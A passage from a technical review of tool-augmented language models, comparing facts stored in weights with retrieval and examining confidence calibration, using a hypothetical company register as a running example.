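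Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, studied tool outputs specifically. They had seven models answer each question once from memory and once with tools, then showed each model both of its answers and asked it to resolve any conflict. GPT-4o and the other large models wrongly favoured memory about as often as they wrongly favoured the tool, roughly 40% each. The three weakest models almost never chose the tool's answer. Warning the models about possible misinformation reduced conflicts by only a few points. These results are hard to apply to the register because the models are old, most of the questions came from mathematics and exams, and the paper describes its two bias measures in more than one way.

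*Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models became steadily more likely to give the memorised answer as the context grew longer. This is a concern for research tasks with dozens of tool calls, where Lind's name might appear once among many pages of other text.

Always favouring the context over stored knowledge would also cause problems. *Task Matters* (2025) found that contradictory text in the prompt also lowered performance on tasks that needed only stored knowledge.

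### Searching from memory

A fresh reply can correct an outdated fact only if the model calls the tool. Methods such as AdaSearch and R1-Searcher++ teach a model when to skip a search, based on whether its answers were right during training. If the model learned then that it could name the head of Tarnholt Ferries without searching, it probably won't check the register after May either, so it won't encounter the conflict between Quill and Lind.

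Stored knowledge also affects models that do search. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) examines this with BrowseComp, a test of hard web research. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then gave six models a search tool whose document collection no longer contained any page supporting the right answer.

| Model | Correct without tools (%) | Correct with search, supporting pages removed (%) |
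|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average of six models | 26.1 | 6.2 |

The models did much worse with this search tool than with none. The remaining collection included pages chosen to look relevant, so the drop partly reflects how easily such pages mislead a model. The drop also means that a model can abandon a correct stored answer just because a search fails to confirm it.

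In the search logs of every model examined, more than half of the queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned a page that supported the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. This habit could reinforce a stale fact. A model that starts from Quill might search for "Marta Quill Tarnholt Ferries" and find plenty of old pages that support that answer.

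The researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days, to test how well models search when they can't rely on memory. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their scores on BrowseComp. Harder questions don't seem to explain the drop, because people solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp.

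DeepSeek v3.2 also overtook GLM 5.1, falling from 51.4% to 37.6% while GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0% to 33.9%. These results concern stored knowledge in general, most of which probably came from pretraining. The experiments don't isolate the effect of training on tool-call traces.

### Repeated updating

To keep the weights current, a developer has to store new facts repeatedly, each time replacing outdated facts and keeping those that are still true. The Wikipedia task used for Speculative Self-Distillation added material on a single recent cyclone, so it didn't test whether the method could do this over many rounds.

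*RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep earlier facts. It duplicates the feed-forward layers of a Qwen3 model. One copy, the Basic Expert, keeps its original weights, while the other, the Knowledge Expert, stores new text. At each layer, a small router sends each token to one of the two copies.

They stored about 170,000 Chinese news documents from June and July 2025, along with English translations. They cut the documents into roughly 1.6 million fragments, each with a title and three consecutive sentences. Training then has three stages:

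1. The model learns to predict the fragments and the full documents. Only two of the weight matrices in each layer of the Knowledge Expert change.
2. SFT teaches the model to write out a relevant fragment from memory and then answer from it. The stored text stays frozen, and only the router and a gate inside the Knowledge Expert change.
3. RL rewards the model for reproducing the right fragment and for answering correctly.

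In effect, the model searches its own weights. The 8-billion-parameter version answered 35.1% of the English questions correctly, up from 6.75% before training. Retrieving one document from an ordinary index gave 33.8%, and the best retrieval system in the comparison reached 39.5%. RING began responding after 0.40 seconds, about a tenth of the time the best retrieval system took.

Xu and colleagues then added documents in sequence, from 20,000 to 100,000. With ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, accuracy fell from about 27% to 12%. RING's accuracy stayed above 30%, and above 33% when the researchers mixed earlier data into each round. Keeping new knowledge in its own set of weights seems to protect it well, at least over this range.

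The experiment doesn't cover replaced facts. Its questions test whether the model can recall a document, not whether it can tell which of two conflicting documents is current. RING also has no step that deletes an old fragment or marks it as superseded. If one article names Quill and a later one names Lind, both go into the same expert, and the model could write out either. RING keeps a date only if it appears in the title or the three sentences. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that RING is less suitable for facts that change quickly, because updating it takes more training, while an ordinary index only needs documents added or deleted. They also warn that the model may distort a fragment as it writes it out, so what looks like a quotation from a source may not be one.

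*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trains a model on both the old and new versions of a replaced fact, treating the old one as the right answer for an earlier period. The model first continues pretraining on text about both versions, then trains on pairs of answers with a modified form of DPO. On questions that name an earlier period, the model scored 0.782 after the first step and 0.954 after the second. Methods that edit the weights directly to insert a new fact scored at most 0.303 on the same questions.

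Most of the answer pairs differed only in style, and ordinary DPO made the model less likely to produce facts it had just learned. The model scored 0.738 overall with ordinary DPO, which was lower than with no preference training, and 0.982 with the modified DPO loss. The training data included both the old and the new facts, so the test measures whether the model picks the right one for the period, not whether it retains an old fact without further training on it.

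With this approach, the developer would train the model on the statements that Quill headed Tarnholt Ferries until May 2026 and that Lind has headed it since. The developer would have to query the register again after the change to write these statements.

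## How confident models are after using or absorbing a tool

An answer naming Marta Quill reads the same whether the model has just queried the register, remembers an old entry or is guessing. A stated confidence could tell users which answers to check if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by their stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups:

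$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers and $n_b$ is the number in group $b$. The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $q_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a model names ten chief executives, five of them with 90% confidence and five with 60%.

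| Confidence | Answers | Right | Added to ECE | Added to Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15 | (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.165 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.10 | (2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.140 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.305 |

If the model had given 50% confidence for all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, because half the answers are right. But that confidence wouldn't help anyone find the wrong ones, so researchers often add a third measure, AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model in the table scores 0.60, while a model that always assigns 50% confidence scores 0.5, which is chance level.

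### Search makes a model surer of its mistakes

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how a search engine and a code interpreter affect a model's confidence. They studied search on factual questions and the interpreter on mathematics. In each case, they tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without tools, with a prompt that offered the tool, and after RL that taught it to use the tool. The RL for search used the Search-R1 method.

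Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, then mean confidence on wrong answers. The confidence figures cover only questions that the model got wrong in all three settings, so they can be compared across settings.

| Question set and tool | No tool | Tool offered in prompt | Tool after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5 / 0.879 | 34.3 / 0.901 | 43.1 / 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7 / 0.859 | 22.4 / 0.911 | 27.4 / 0.967 |
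| MATH-500, code | 63.4 / 0.971 | 48.6 / 0.913 | 77.0 / 0.890 |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2 / 0.968 | 4.4 / 0.915 | 18.2 / 0.868 |

With search, the model became more accurate but also more confident in the answers it still got wrong. With code, it became less confident in its wrong answers, even when prompting alone led it to use the tool badly and its accuracy fell.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that search worsened calibration, but confidence on wrong answers is only part of calibration. With search, the expected calibration error (ECE) on Natural Questions after RL was 0.528. Without tools, only 15.5% of answers were right, so if the model's confidence averaged about 0.88 over all questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have been about 0.72. Search probably narrowed the overall gap while making the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

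They explain this by the different feedback the two tools give. A search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, and the model may treat having searched as enough checking. Pages that share words with the question can also look like support for an answer. Code can fail visibly, for instance with a syntax error, which gives the model a sign that something is wrong.

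This fits the finding that models fabricate far less after an explicit tool error than after an unusable reply marked "OK". However, the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the kinds of question and the RL methods also differed between the two tools. A direct test would keep the questions the same and have the search engine report when it finds nothing relevant.

The company register has features of both categories. Xuan and colleagues group SQL queries with code, because the queries run deterministically, and group information-retrieval tools with search. A badly written query to the register would produce an error, but one that returned Edwin Marsh would not. By their explanation, the register should affect confidence much as search does.

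### Rewarding accurate confidence

Their remedy, Calibration Agentic RL (CAR), asks the model to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with its answer and includes that number in the reward. A badly formatted response incurs a penalty. The simplest version subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward for a right answer:

$$R = y - \lambda (q - y)^2,$$

with $\lambda = 1$. A right answer given with zero confidence then earns $1 - 1 = 0$. A wrong answer given with zero confidence also earns $0 - 0 = 0$, so a model that expects to have no confidence gains nothing by being right.

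The margin-separated reward removes this tie:

$$R_{\text{margin}} = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1 - (1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if it is wrong,} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive numbers that set how much confidence matters.

| Reward | Right, 0% confident | Wrong, 0% confident | Right, 100% confident | Wrong, 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
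| Plain Brier, $\lambda = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Weighted Brier, $\lambda = 1/3$ | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Margin-separated | 1 | 0 | $1+\beta_1$ | $-\beta_2$ |

The tie matters most on hard questions. If a model has probability $p$ of being right and reports $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward under the plain Brier version is $p^2$, so raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01. With the margin-separated reward and $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, the expected reward is $p + \beta p^2$, so the same improvement adds at least 0.10.

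The two $\beta$ values must be equal for a model to get the highest average reward by reporting its actual chance of being right. If $\beta_1$ were twice $\beta_2$, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get the highest average reward by claiming 67%.

Xuan and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a fixed copy of Wikipedia to search. The table shows the results for the 3B model. SimpleQA Verified is a set of factual questions that they didn't use for training.

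| Reward | Natural Questions accuracy (%) | Natural Questions ECE | SimpleQA Verified accuracy (%) | SimpleQA Verified ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, no confidence reward | 43.1 | 0.528 | 34.8 | 0.610 |
| Plain Brier | 22.3 | 0.091 | 21.2 | 0.027 |
| Weighted Brier | 44.5 | 0.307 | 35.8 | 0.203 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5 | 0.303 | 36.6 | 0.192 |

The plain Brier reward gave the best calibration, but it cut accuracy on Natural Questions by almost half. The margin-separated reward kept accuracy and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 23% to 68% across the three models and three question sets, with the largest reduction on SimpleQA Verified. An ECE of 0.303 is still poor, because confidence and accuracy then differ by about 30 percentage points on average.

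The trained models also seem to state few confidence values between 0 and 100%. If every stated confidence is either 0 or 100%, the ECE and the Brier score are equal. For the 3B model trained with the margin-separated reward, the two scores were nearly equal: 0.303 and 0.303 on Natural Questions, 0.286 and 0.289 on HotpotQA, and 0.192 and 0.191 on SimpleQA Verified.

When Xuan and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia collection with live web search, the trained models were still better calibrated than the Search-R1 versions, and their accuracy was within one point. But live search raised the 3B model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified to 76.2%. At that accuracy, even a model that always claimed 100% confidence would overstate its accuracy by only about 24 points, so there was less overconfidence to correct.

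CAR also helped with the code interpreter, reducing ECE on MATH-500 from 0.151 to 0.057. On the much harder AIME problems, ECE fell from about 0.69 to between 0.52 and 0.57. A code interpreter may lower confidence in wrong answers, but this model's confidence was still unreliable on problems it usually failed.

### Copying the confidence of a teacher that can see the answer

Once a trainer removes the tool and puts its facts into the weights, the model's confidence depends partly on the training method. In self-distillation, the teacher has the register's entry in its prompt and can reasonably be certain about Quill. If the teacher's answers include a stated confidence, the student learns to match that certainty, even though it won't have the entry when a user asks.

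Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Certainty* using SDFT, the self-distillation method from Shenfeld and colleagues, on science questions and tool-use tasks. The results below are for Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Accuracy before → after (%) | Mean confidence before → after (%) | Gap before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 31.0 → 49.1 | 89.7 → 97.2 | 58.7 → 48.1 |
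| Tool use | 64.7 → 67.6 | 97.1 → 99.6 | 32.4 → 32.0 |

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, self-distillation raised both confidence and accuracy, but accuracy rose more. The gap between them shrank in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two distillation methods. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse. The clearer harm is that stated confidence became less informative. On the tool-use tasks, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 39.6% to 8.5%, largely because nearly every answer came with almost full confidence.

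Their fix, CaOPD, replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate. Suppose the student answers the Tarnholt question eight times without the register and names Quill three times. The training target keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but changes the stated confidence to 3/8, or about 38%. CaOPD reduced ECE from 0.486 to 0.266 on the science questions and from 0.321 to 0.228 on tool use, with no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also compared a version of CaOPD with CAR on tool use. CAR scored 60.2%, the CaOPD version 70.9%, and ordinary GRPO 65.7%, so CAR may reduce accuracy somewhat outside the search tasks in its original paper.

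These tests used new questions, so the student had no reason to be as certain as a teacher that had seen the solution. With stored facts, users ask the same questions that training covered. The teacher's certainty about Quill is appropriate if the student has stored her name in its weights, and misleading if it hasn't. CaOPD could distinguish these cases, but it needs an answer key. If the key came from the false register entry, it would train the model to be confident about Edwin Marsh.

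### Confidence after facts enter the weights

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring what a trainer would need to know. They trained seven models on factual questions with closed-book SFT. In a separate prompt, they asked each model whether it could answer each question correctly, and used the relative probability of "yes" as its confidence.

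Accuracy rose in all seven models, but AUROC fell in six. A further experiment with Qwen2.5-7B compared TriviaQA questions used in training with held-out ones.

| Questions | Accuracy before → after (%) | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 68.0 → 87.4 | 0.702 → 0.458 |
| Held out | 67.2 → 54.6 | 0.688 → 0.519 |

After training, the model answered many more of the trained questions correctly, but its yes-or-no judgement was slightly worse than chance at identifying which ones it got right. Outdated judgements alone probably don't explain this. If the judgements had stayed the same and the newly learned answers were a random sample of the model's earlier errors, AUROC would have fallen only to about 0.66. Training on short answers might have disrupted how the model responds to yes-or-no prompts, but another measure, based on output probabilities, also fell on the trained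 questions, from 0.723 to 0.590.

Further training can repair much of this. When Fu and colleagues followed the factual training with SFT on the yes-or-no judgements, AUROC rose above its original level in all seven models, and accuracy fell by at most one point. They also propose training the judgement on several saved versions of the model, so that the same question can be labelled "no" early in training and "yes" once the model has learned the answer.

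Editing a fact into the weights can instead make a model underconfident. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, and counted the new answer as correct. They measured confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens. After edits with the ROME method, Llama3.2-3B gave the new answer to 67.3% of reworded questions, but its average confidence was about 16 percentage points lower.

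Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing only has to make the new answer more likely than the others, so it can stop well short of certainty. The protective self-distillation described earlier could also stop short, leaving "Quill" with a probability of about 0.5. This is compatible with the results on overconfidence, because a model can give a name a probability of 0.5 and still write "99% confident" after it.

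Training on new facts can also affect a model's confidence on unrelated questions. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, trained Qwen3-4B on facts about invented authors and then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With ordinary SFT, accuracy fell by 13.9 points and the Brier score worsened by 14.7 points (0.147 on the scale used above). Their method, which takes smaller training steps when the loss is high, limited the fall in accuracy to 2.6 points, but the Brier score still worsened by 9.1 points. Wrong answers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the worse Brier score.

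The mix of known and unknown facts in the training data probably affects confidence too. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that confidence rises quickly on facts a model already knows, while unknown facts help its calibration. Dang and colleagues found that ending the training with known facts protects old knowledge, but this might also make the model overconfident. They measured accuracy, so a trainer who uses this method would need to check confidence separately.

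The main evidence on false facts concerns how firmly a model holds them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting each false claim, mixed with ordinary web text. Unless a claim contradicted basic world knowledge, the model usually kept asserting it even after a prompt warned that its training had included something false, and it tended to hold its position when another model argued against the claim. Inside the model, these claims often looked similar to real knowledge. The study used far more text than a few register traces would contain, and it didn't measure stated confidence. Still, asking a model to think again is unlikely to expose a well-learned false name.

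### A test with true, missing and false facts

None of these experiments stored a tool's results in a model's weights and then compared the model's confidence in those facts with and without the tool. Researchers could do this with a register of invented companies, randomly assigning each company to one of three groups that differ only in training. Before and after training, they would ask the model for a name and how confident it is in that answer.

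| What training contained | Closed-book question | Question with a correct register |
|---|---|---|
| The true name | Does confidence match accuracy? | Does a matching reply raise confidence? |
| No entry for the company | Does the model admit that it doesn't know? | How far does it trust a name that is new to it? |
| A false name | Is it as confident as it is about true names? | Does it switch to the true name, and how confidently? |

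The names that appeared in training also need to be split into those the model learned and those it didn't. High confidence about the names it didn't learn would suggest that it had copied a teacher's certainty. Another run, in which the register sometimes returns a wrong name, would show whether the model's confidence when using the tool matches how often the tool is right.

It matters to ask for the model's confidence before training, because confidence can look good overall without tracking what the model has learned. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compared saved versions of the same models from different points in pretraining. Reusing an earlier version's confidence scores for later versions still gave an AUROC above 0.8 over all questions. On questions that one version got right and another got wrong, the AUROC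 was 0.5, because the reused score was the same for both versions. For the invented companies, it is therefore useful to compare the model's confidence on the same question before and after it learns the answer.

There is some evidence that models can learn to judge their knowledge of new facts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) first taught a model fictional facts, then trained it to judge its own knowledge of ordinary trivia. It also got better at judging its knowledge of the fictional facts, although it had never practised on them. The test could include a model trained this way.

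Suppose 5% of the entries in training are false, the model learns every entry, and nothing distinguishes the false ones. The model can then do no better than give every entry 95% confidence. This is perfectly calibrated over the whole register, but it doesn't warn a user about Marsh. If 10% of the true entries then go out of date within a year, the right confidence falls to about 86%, while the model's stated confidence may stay at 95%. Researchers should therefore report each group separately and calculate overall ECE with a realistic share of false entries. With about 400 companies in each group, they could measure accuracy to within roughly five percentage points.

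The register could affect a model's confidence even when the model can see the register's reply. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary models with ones trained to store very few facts. When answering from supplied text, the ordinary model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, compared with 0.091 for the model trained to store few facts. This is one comparison between small models, but it is a reason to test both the original and the trained model with the register.

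Researchers should also repeat the test on the exact version they plan to release, because *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that calibration can decline considerably from one pass through the training data to the next. The answer key has to come from the list of true names, not from the training traces.

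## Stored facts compared with retrieval at the time of the question

A developer with traces from the company register can train a model to memorize the register's contents, or have the model look them up for each question. Papers often call the second option retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), particularly when a search system finds passages and adds them to the prompt before the model writes.

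### How many facts fit in the weights

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved a limit on storage by counting. Take a database of $N$ people with several attributes, such as birthplace and occupation, and let $|V_a|$ be the number of possible values for attribute $a$. The number of possible databases is

$$\Big(\prod_a |V_a|\Big)^N.$$

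A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ different settings of its weights, and each setting gives one fixed set of answers. If the model is to be able to store any of these databases, it needs at least as many settings as there are databases. Taking logarithms of both numbers gives

$$P \ge \frac{N}{b}\sum_a \log_2 |V_a|,$$

so the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of people. Houliston and colleagues used a database of invented people with four attributes:

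| Attribute | Possible values | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 7 | 2.81 |
| Birth date | 16,800 | 14.04 |
| Current address | 213 | 7.73 |
| Occupation | 100 | 6.64 |
| Total | | 31.22 |

Facts about a million people therefore take up about 31.2 million bits. With 16-bit parameters, storing them requires at least about 2 million parameters. In practice, models store far less than 16 bits per parameter. Houliston and colleagues cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a million people would require about 15.6 million parameters.

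That is tiny by current standards. At the same rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold these four facts about roughly 500 million people, if it stored nothing else. So a company register would fit easily, and total capacity is rarely a good reason to prefer retrieval.

Capacity matters more for adapters, which are much smaller. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters on invented names and phone numbers. Each adapter worked well up to a certain amount of data and then got worse. Adapters with a lower rank (the setting that determines their size) reached that point sooner. Splitting a large phone book among several small adapters worked better than using one large adapter, as long as the researchers always picked the right one. In a test on research papers where a search system picked the adapter, accuracy could fall below that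 of a single adapter holding everything. Dividing facts among adapters therefore requires a search step, which storing facts in the weights was supposed to avoid.

### A small model can query a database of any size

Houliston and colleagues also proved that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer questions from a database of any size. Its number of parameters depends on how many attributes there are, but not on how many people. The proof builds a model that does the following:

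1. It recognises the attribute from the wording of the question, such as "Where was ... born?"
2. It writes the part of the query that asks for that attribute.
3. It copies the person's name from the question into the query.
4. It copies the database's reply into the answer.

The facts still take up space, but in the database rather than in the weights. The proof assumes fixed question wordings and a correct database. If the register wrongly returns Edwin Marsh, the last step copies that name into the answer. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will produce them.

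The researchers trained very small models from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, to see what training finds in practice. Models that had to memorise the facts needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact. A fact in this database averages 7.8 bits, so these models stored about one bit per parameter.

For models that could query the database, the number of parameters needed stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, the models mostly memorised their training data, and on a database of new people they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. With more facts, they learned to write queries that also worked for new people. This suggests that a developer who wants to teach tool use should collect traces about many different companies.

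### Side effects on other abilities

Houliston and colleagues then fine-tuned six existing models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on 500 to 50,000 facts. They measured the change in accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Models that learned to query the database kept almost all of their original accuracy, while those that memorised the facts lost some. Smaller models were especially affected, but even the larger ones declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Most of the loss came early in training.

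Learning to use the tool took fewer than 20 training steps regardless of how many facts the database held, while memorising took longer as that number grew. Tool training was slightly unstable, and the researchers recommend stopping once the model has learned to query.

They attribute the lost accuracy partly to limited capacity, but that is unlikely because, at 2 bits per parameter, 50,000 facts take up about 195,000 parameters, or 0.14% of the smallest model. Interference between new and old knowledge, as in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, seems a better explanation. If so, changing the training method could reduce the drop in accuracy.

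There is some evidence that a model can store documents in its weights without losing other abilities. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) stored documents in Qwen3-8B and then tested its mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following. LoRA adapters left these abilities intact at every size tested, while full fine-tuning severely damaged them. But each adapter held only one document, so this doesn't show that a large register could be stored as safely.

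### Fine-tuning and retrieval on new facts

An early comparison favoured retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events after their models' training data ended. Mistral 7B scored 48.1% without help and 87.5% with retrieval. Fine-tuning on the source articles raised its score only to 50.4%, or 58.8% when the training data included ten paraphrases of each passage. Using retrieval with the fine-tuned model gave 83.0%, worse than retrieval alone.

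That fine-tuning used plain next-token training, which stores facts poorly. Yang, Song and colleagues added training on questions and answers in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026). On questions about events from 2024, Mistral 7B scored 27.6% before training, 32.0% after training on the articles, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after training on questions and answers.

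The last figure is hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same passages, so the model may have practised many of the tested facts. It also practised choosing among four options, which the model with retrieval did not. On an older set of science questions, where new facts matter less, the same kind of training raised accuracy by about 45 points. Much of the gain on the 2024 events may therefore come from learning the multiple-choice format.

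Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, make the strongest case for storing facts in the weights. They trained models on a mixture of generated questions and rewritten documents, then tested them without the documents. Across two models and three question sets, the trained model beat the original model, which used retrieval, in five of six comparisons. To match retrieval on questions about long stories, however, a 14-billion-parameter model needed about 102 times as many generated tokens as the stories contained, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model 813 times as many.

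Rakotonirina and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Averaged over five question sets, Qwen3-8B scored 73.6% with the right document in its prompt, 64.5% with the document in a LoRA adapter and 59.8% after full fine-tuning. Both teams tested Qwen3-8B on QuALITY, which has questions about long texts, and LongHealth, which has questions about fictional patients, so their results are roughly comparable.

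| Accuracy of Qwen3-8B (%) | Stored in the weights | Retrieved passages in the prompt | Right document in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Han and colleagues | 70.1 | 69.2 | – |
| QuALITY, Rakotonirina and colleagues | 73.7 | – | 82.5 |
| LongHealth, Han and colleagues | 76.7 | 73.7 | – |
| LongHealth, Rakotonirina and colleagues | 75.3 | – | 87.4 |

The teams report similar scores for stored facts and disagree mainly because they compared storage with different baselines. Han and colleagues gave the untrained model eight passages chosen by a search system, while Rakotonirina and colleagues gave it the whole document. Good storage can beat a search that misses part of the evidence, but it was clearly worse than having the right document in the prompt. The comparison isn't exact, because the teams also used different prompts and limits on answer length.

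Finding the right text in a company register is usually easy, because a search by company name returns the exact entry. The register therefore resembles the last column more than the middle one. Speculative Self-Distillation did better than retrieved examples, but its search returned other solved problems, so that result doesn't change the comparison.

The accuracy Rakotonirina and colleagues report for stored facts also depends on loading the right adapter. On questions about financial reports, accuracy was 34.5% when they used only the adapter for the top search result, but 4.9% when they averaged the adapters for the top three passages. One adapter trained on all the reports scored 13.0%.

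They also tested cartridges. A cartridge stores a document as a trained version of the internal data that a model normally computes while reading. Cartridges averaged 70.6% with a single document and still worked when the researchers combined several. However, they lowered scores on the general tests by about 6%, mostly in coding. Cartridges have to be loaded for each question, so they are closer to a compressed document than to a fact stored in the model's weights.

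### Up to 99 documents in one adapter

*Data Quality over Capacity* (Figuerola Hurtado, July 2026) reports about 100 training runs that stored between 1 and 99 documents in an adapter for a small Gemma 4 model. The biggest improvement came from cleaning up the training data. With 15 documents, shortening the answers to six words or fewer, dropping trivia and removing duplicates raised accuracy from 57.7% to 85.7%.

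Changing the method helped much less. Adding generated text about how entities in the documents are related left accuracy about the same, at 82.1% compared with 84.0% in a matched run. Figuerola Hurtado's version of cartridges reached only 11.9%, probably because of how it was implemented, since cartridges worked well for Rakotonirina and colleagues.

Some of the 28-point gain may come from an easier test. The test questions reword facts from the training data, so removing trivia from that data probably removed hard questions too. Shorter answers are also easier to reproduce exactly. Figuerola Hurtado notes that separating these effects would require a fixed set of test questions.

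The adapter also had to grow with the number of documents. At rank 64, the share of trained facts it recalled fell from 71.1% with 25 documents to 50.0% with 50. Doubling the rank raised recall to 64.0%. With 99 documents, doubling the rank again made recall worse until Figuerola Hurtado halved the learning rate, which raised recall to 61.6%. Rewriting the older half of the training data to the new standard raised it to 68.4%.

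On the 15 documents, the adapter recalled 84.2% of the facts, compared with 58.9% for the original model with a keyword search. The original model scored only 65.6% even with the right passage in its prompt, partly because the marking was based on expected words, which favoured a model trained to give short answers in that style. Each result comes from a single run. The study is good evidence that training data deserves attention, but weaker evidence that storing facts in the weights works better than retrieving them.

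### What mixed designs gain

A model can both store facts and retrieve text. When Han and colleagues gave their trained models retrieved passages, training plus retrieval did best in all six comparisons.

| Question set and model | Stored only (%) | Retrieval only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Llama | 68.2 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| QuALITY, Qwen | 70.1 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| LongHealth, Llama | 71.2 | 70.0 | 80.3 |
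| LongHealth, Qwen | 76.7 | 73.7 | 82.3 |
| Financial reports, Llama | 52.6 | 48.0 | 54.3 |
| Financial reports, Qwen | 55.5 | 58.8 | 60.2 |

On average, adding training to retrieval raised scores by 5.9 points, and adding retrieval to training raised them by 4.4 points. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also reports that further training on generated text improves results when the model uses retrieval. Back and colleagues found a less consistent benefit on QuALITY. Combining three adapters with the full text raised Qwen3-8B's score from 72.9% to 76.3%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 70.2% to 69.2%.

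The training may have made the models better at reading, rather than storing facts that fill in what the search missed. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mostly Reading* by training a separate adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles, then answering questions about one article with an adapter trained on another. With the article in the prompt, the mismatched adapter gave 82% of the improvement that the matching one did. Without the article, on sentences with a missing fact to fill in, it gave 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

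So most of the improvement with the text in the prompt came from a general skill at finding answers, which an adapter could learn from any article. Han and colleagues saw signs of a similar effect without retrieval, when practice questions about patients helped a model answer questions about stories. To measure what stored facts add to a mixed design, a developer should compare it with a model that also uses retrieval but had the same amount of training on unrelated documents.

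Stored facts may be more useful when a question requires information from several documents and a search finds only some of them. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on facts in separate sentences could sometimes combine two of them to answer a question that the training text never answered directly. The models combined these facts about twice as often as comparable facts from pretraining. The facts probably need to be in the same weights, though. Back and colleagues found that splitting a long story among several adapters made questions about distant parts of the story harder to answer.

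Software can search a database by any column, which is an advantage over facts stored in a model's weights. Houliston and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which language models, including GPT-4, could recall a stored fact but were poor at comparing facts or searching in reverse. A model that can name Marta Quill as the head of Tarnholt Ferries may not be able to say which company she heads, whereas a register allows both lookups if its software supports a search by name.

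### When storage pays for itself

Storage costs money up front and then saves a little on every question. If training costs $C$ and each question answered from memory saves $s$, storage breaks even after

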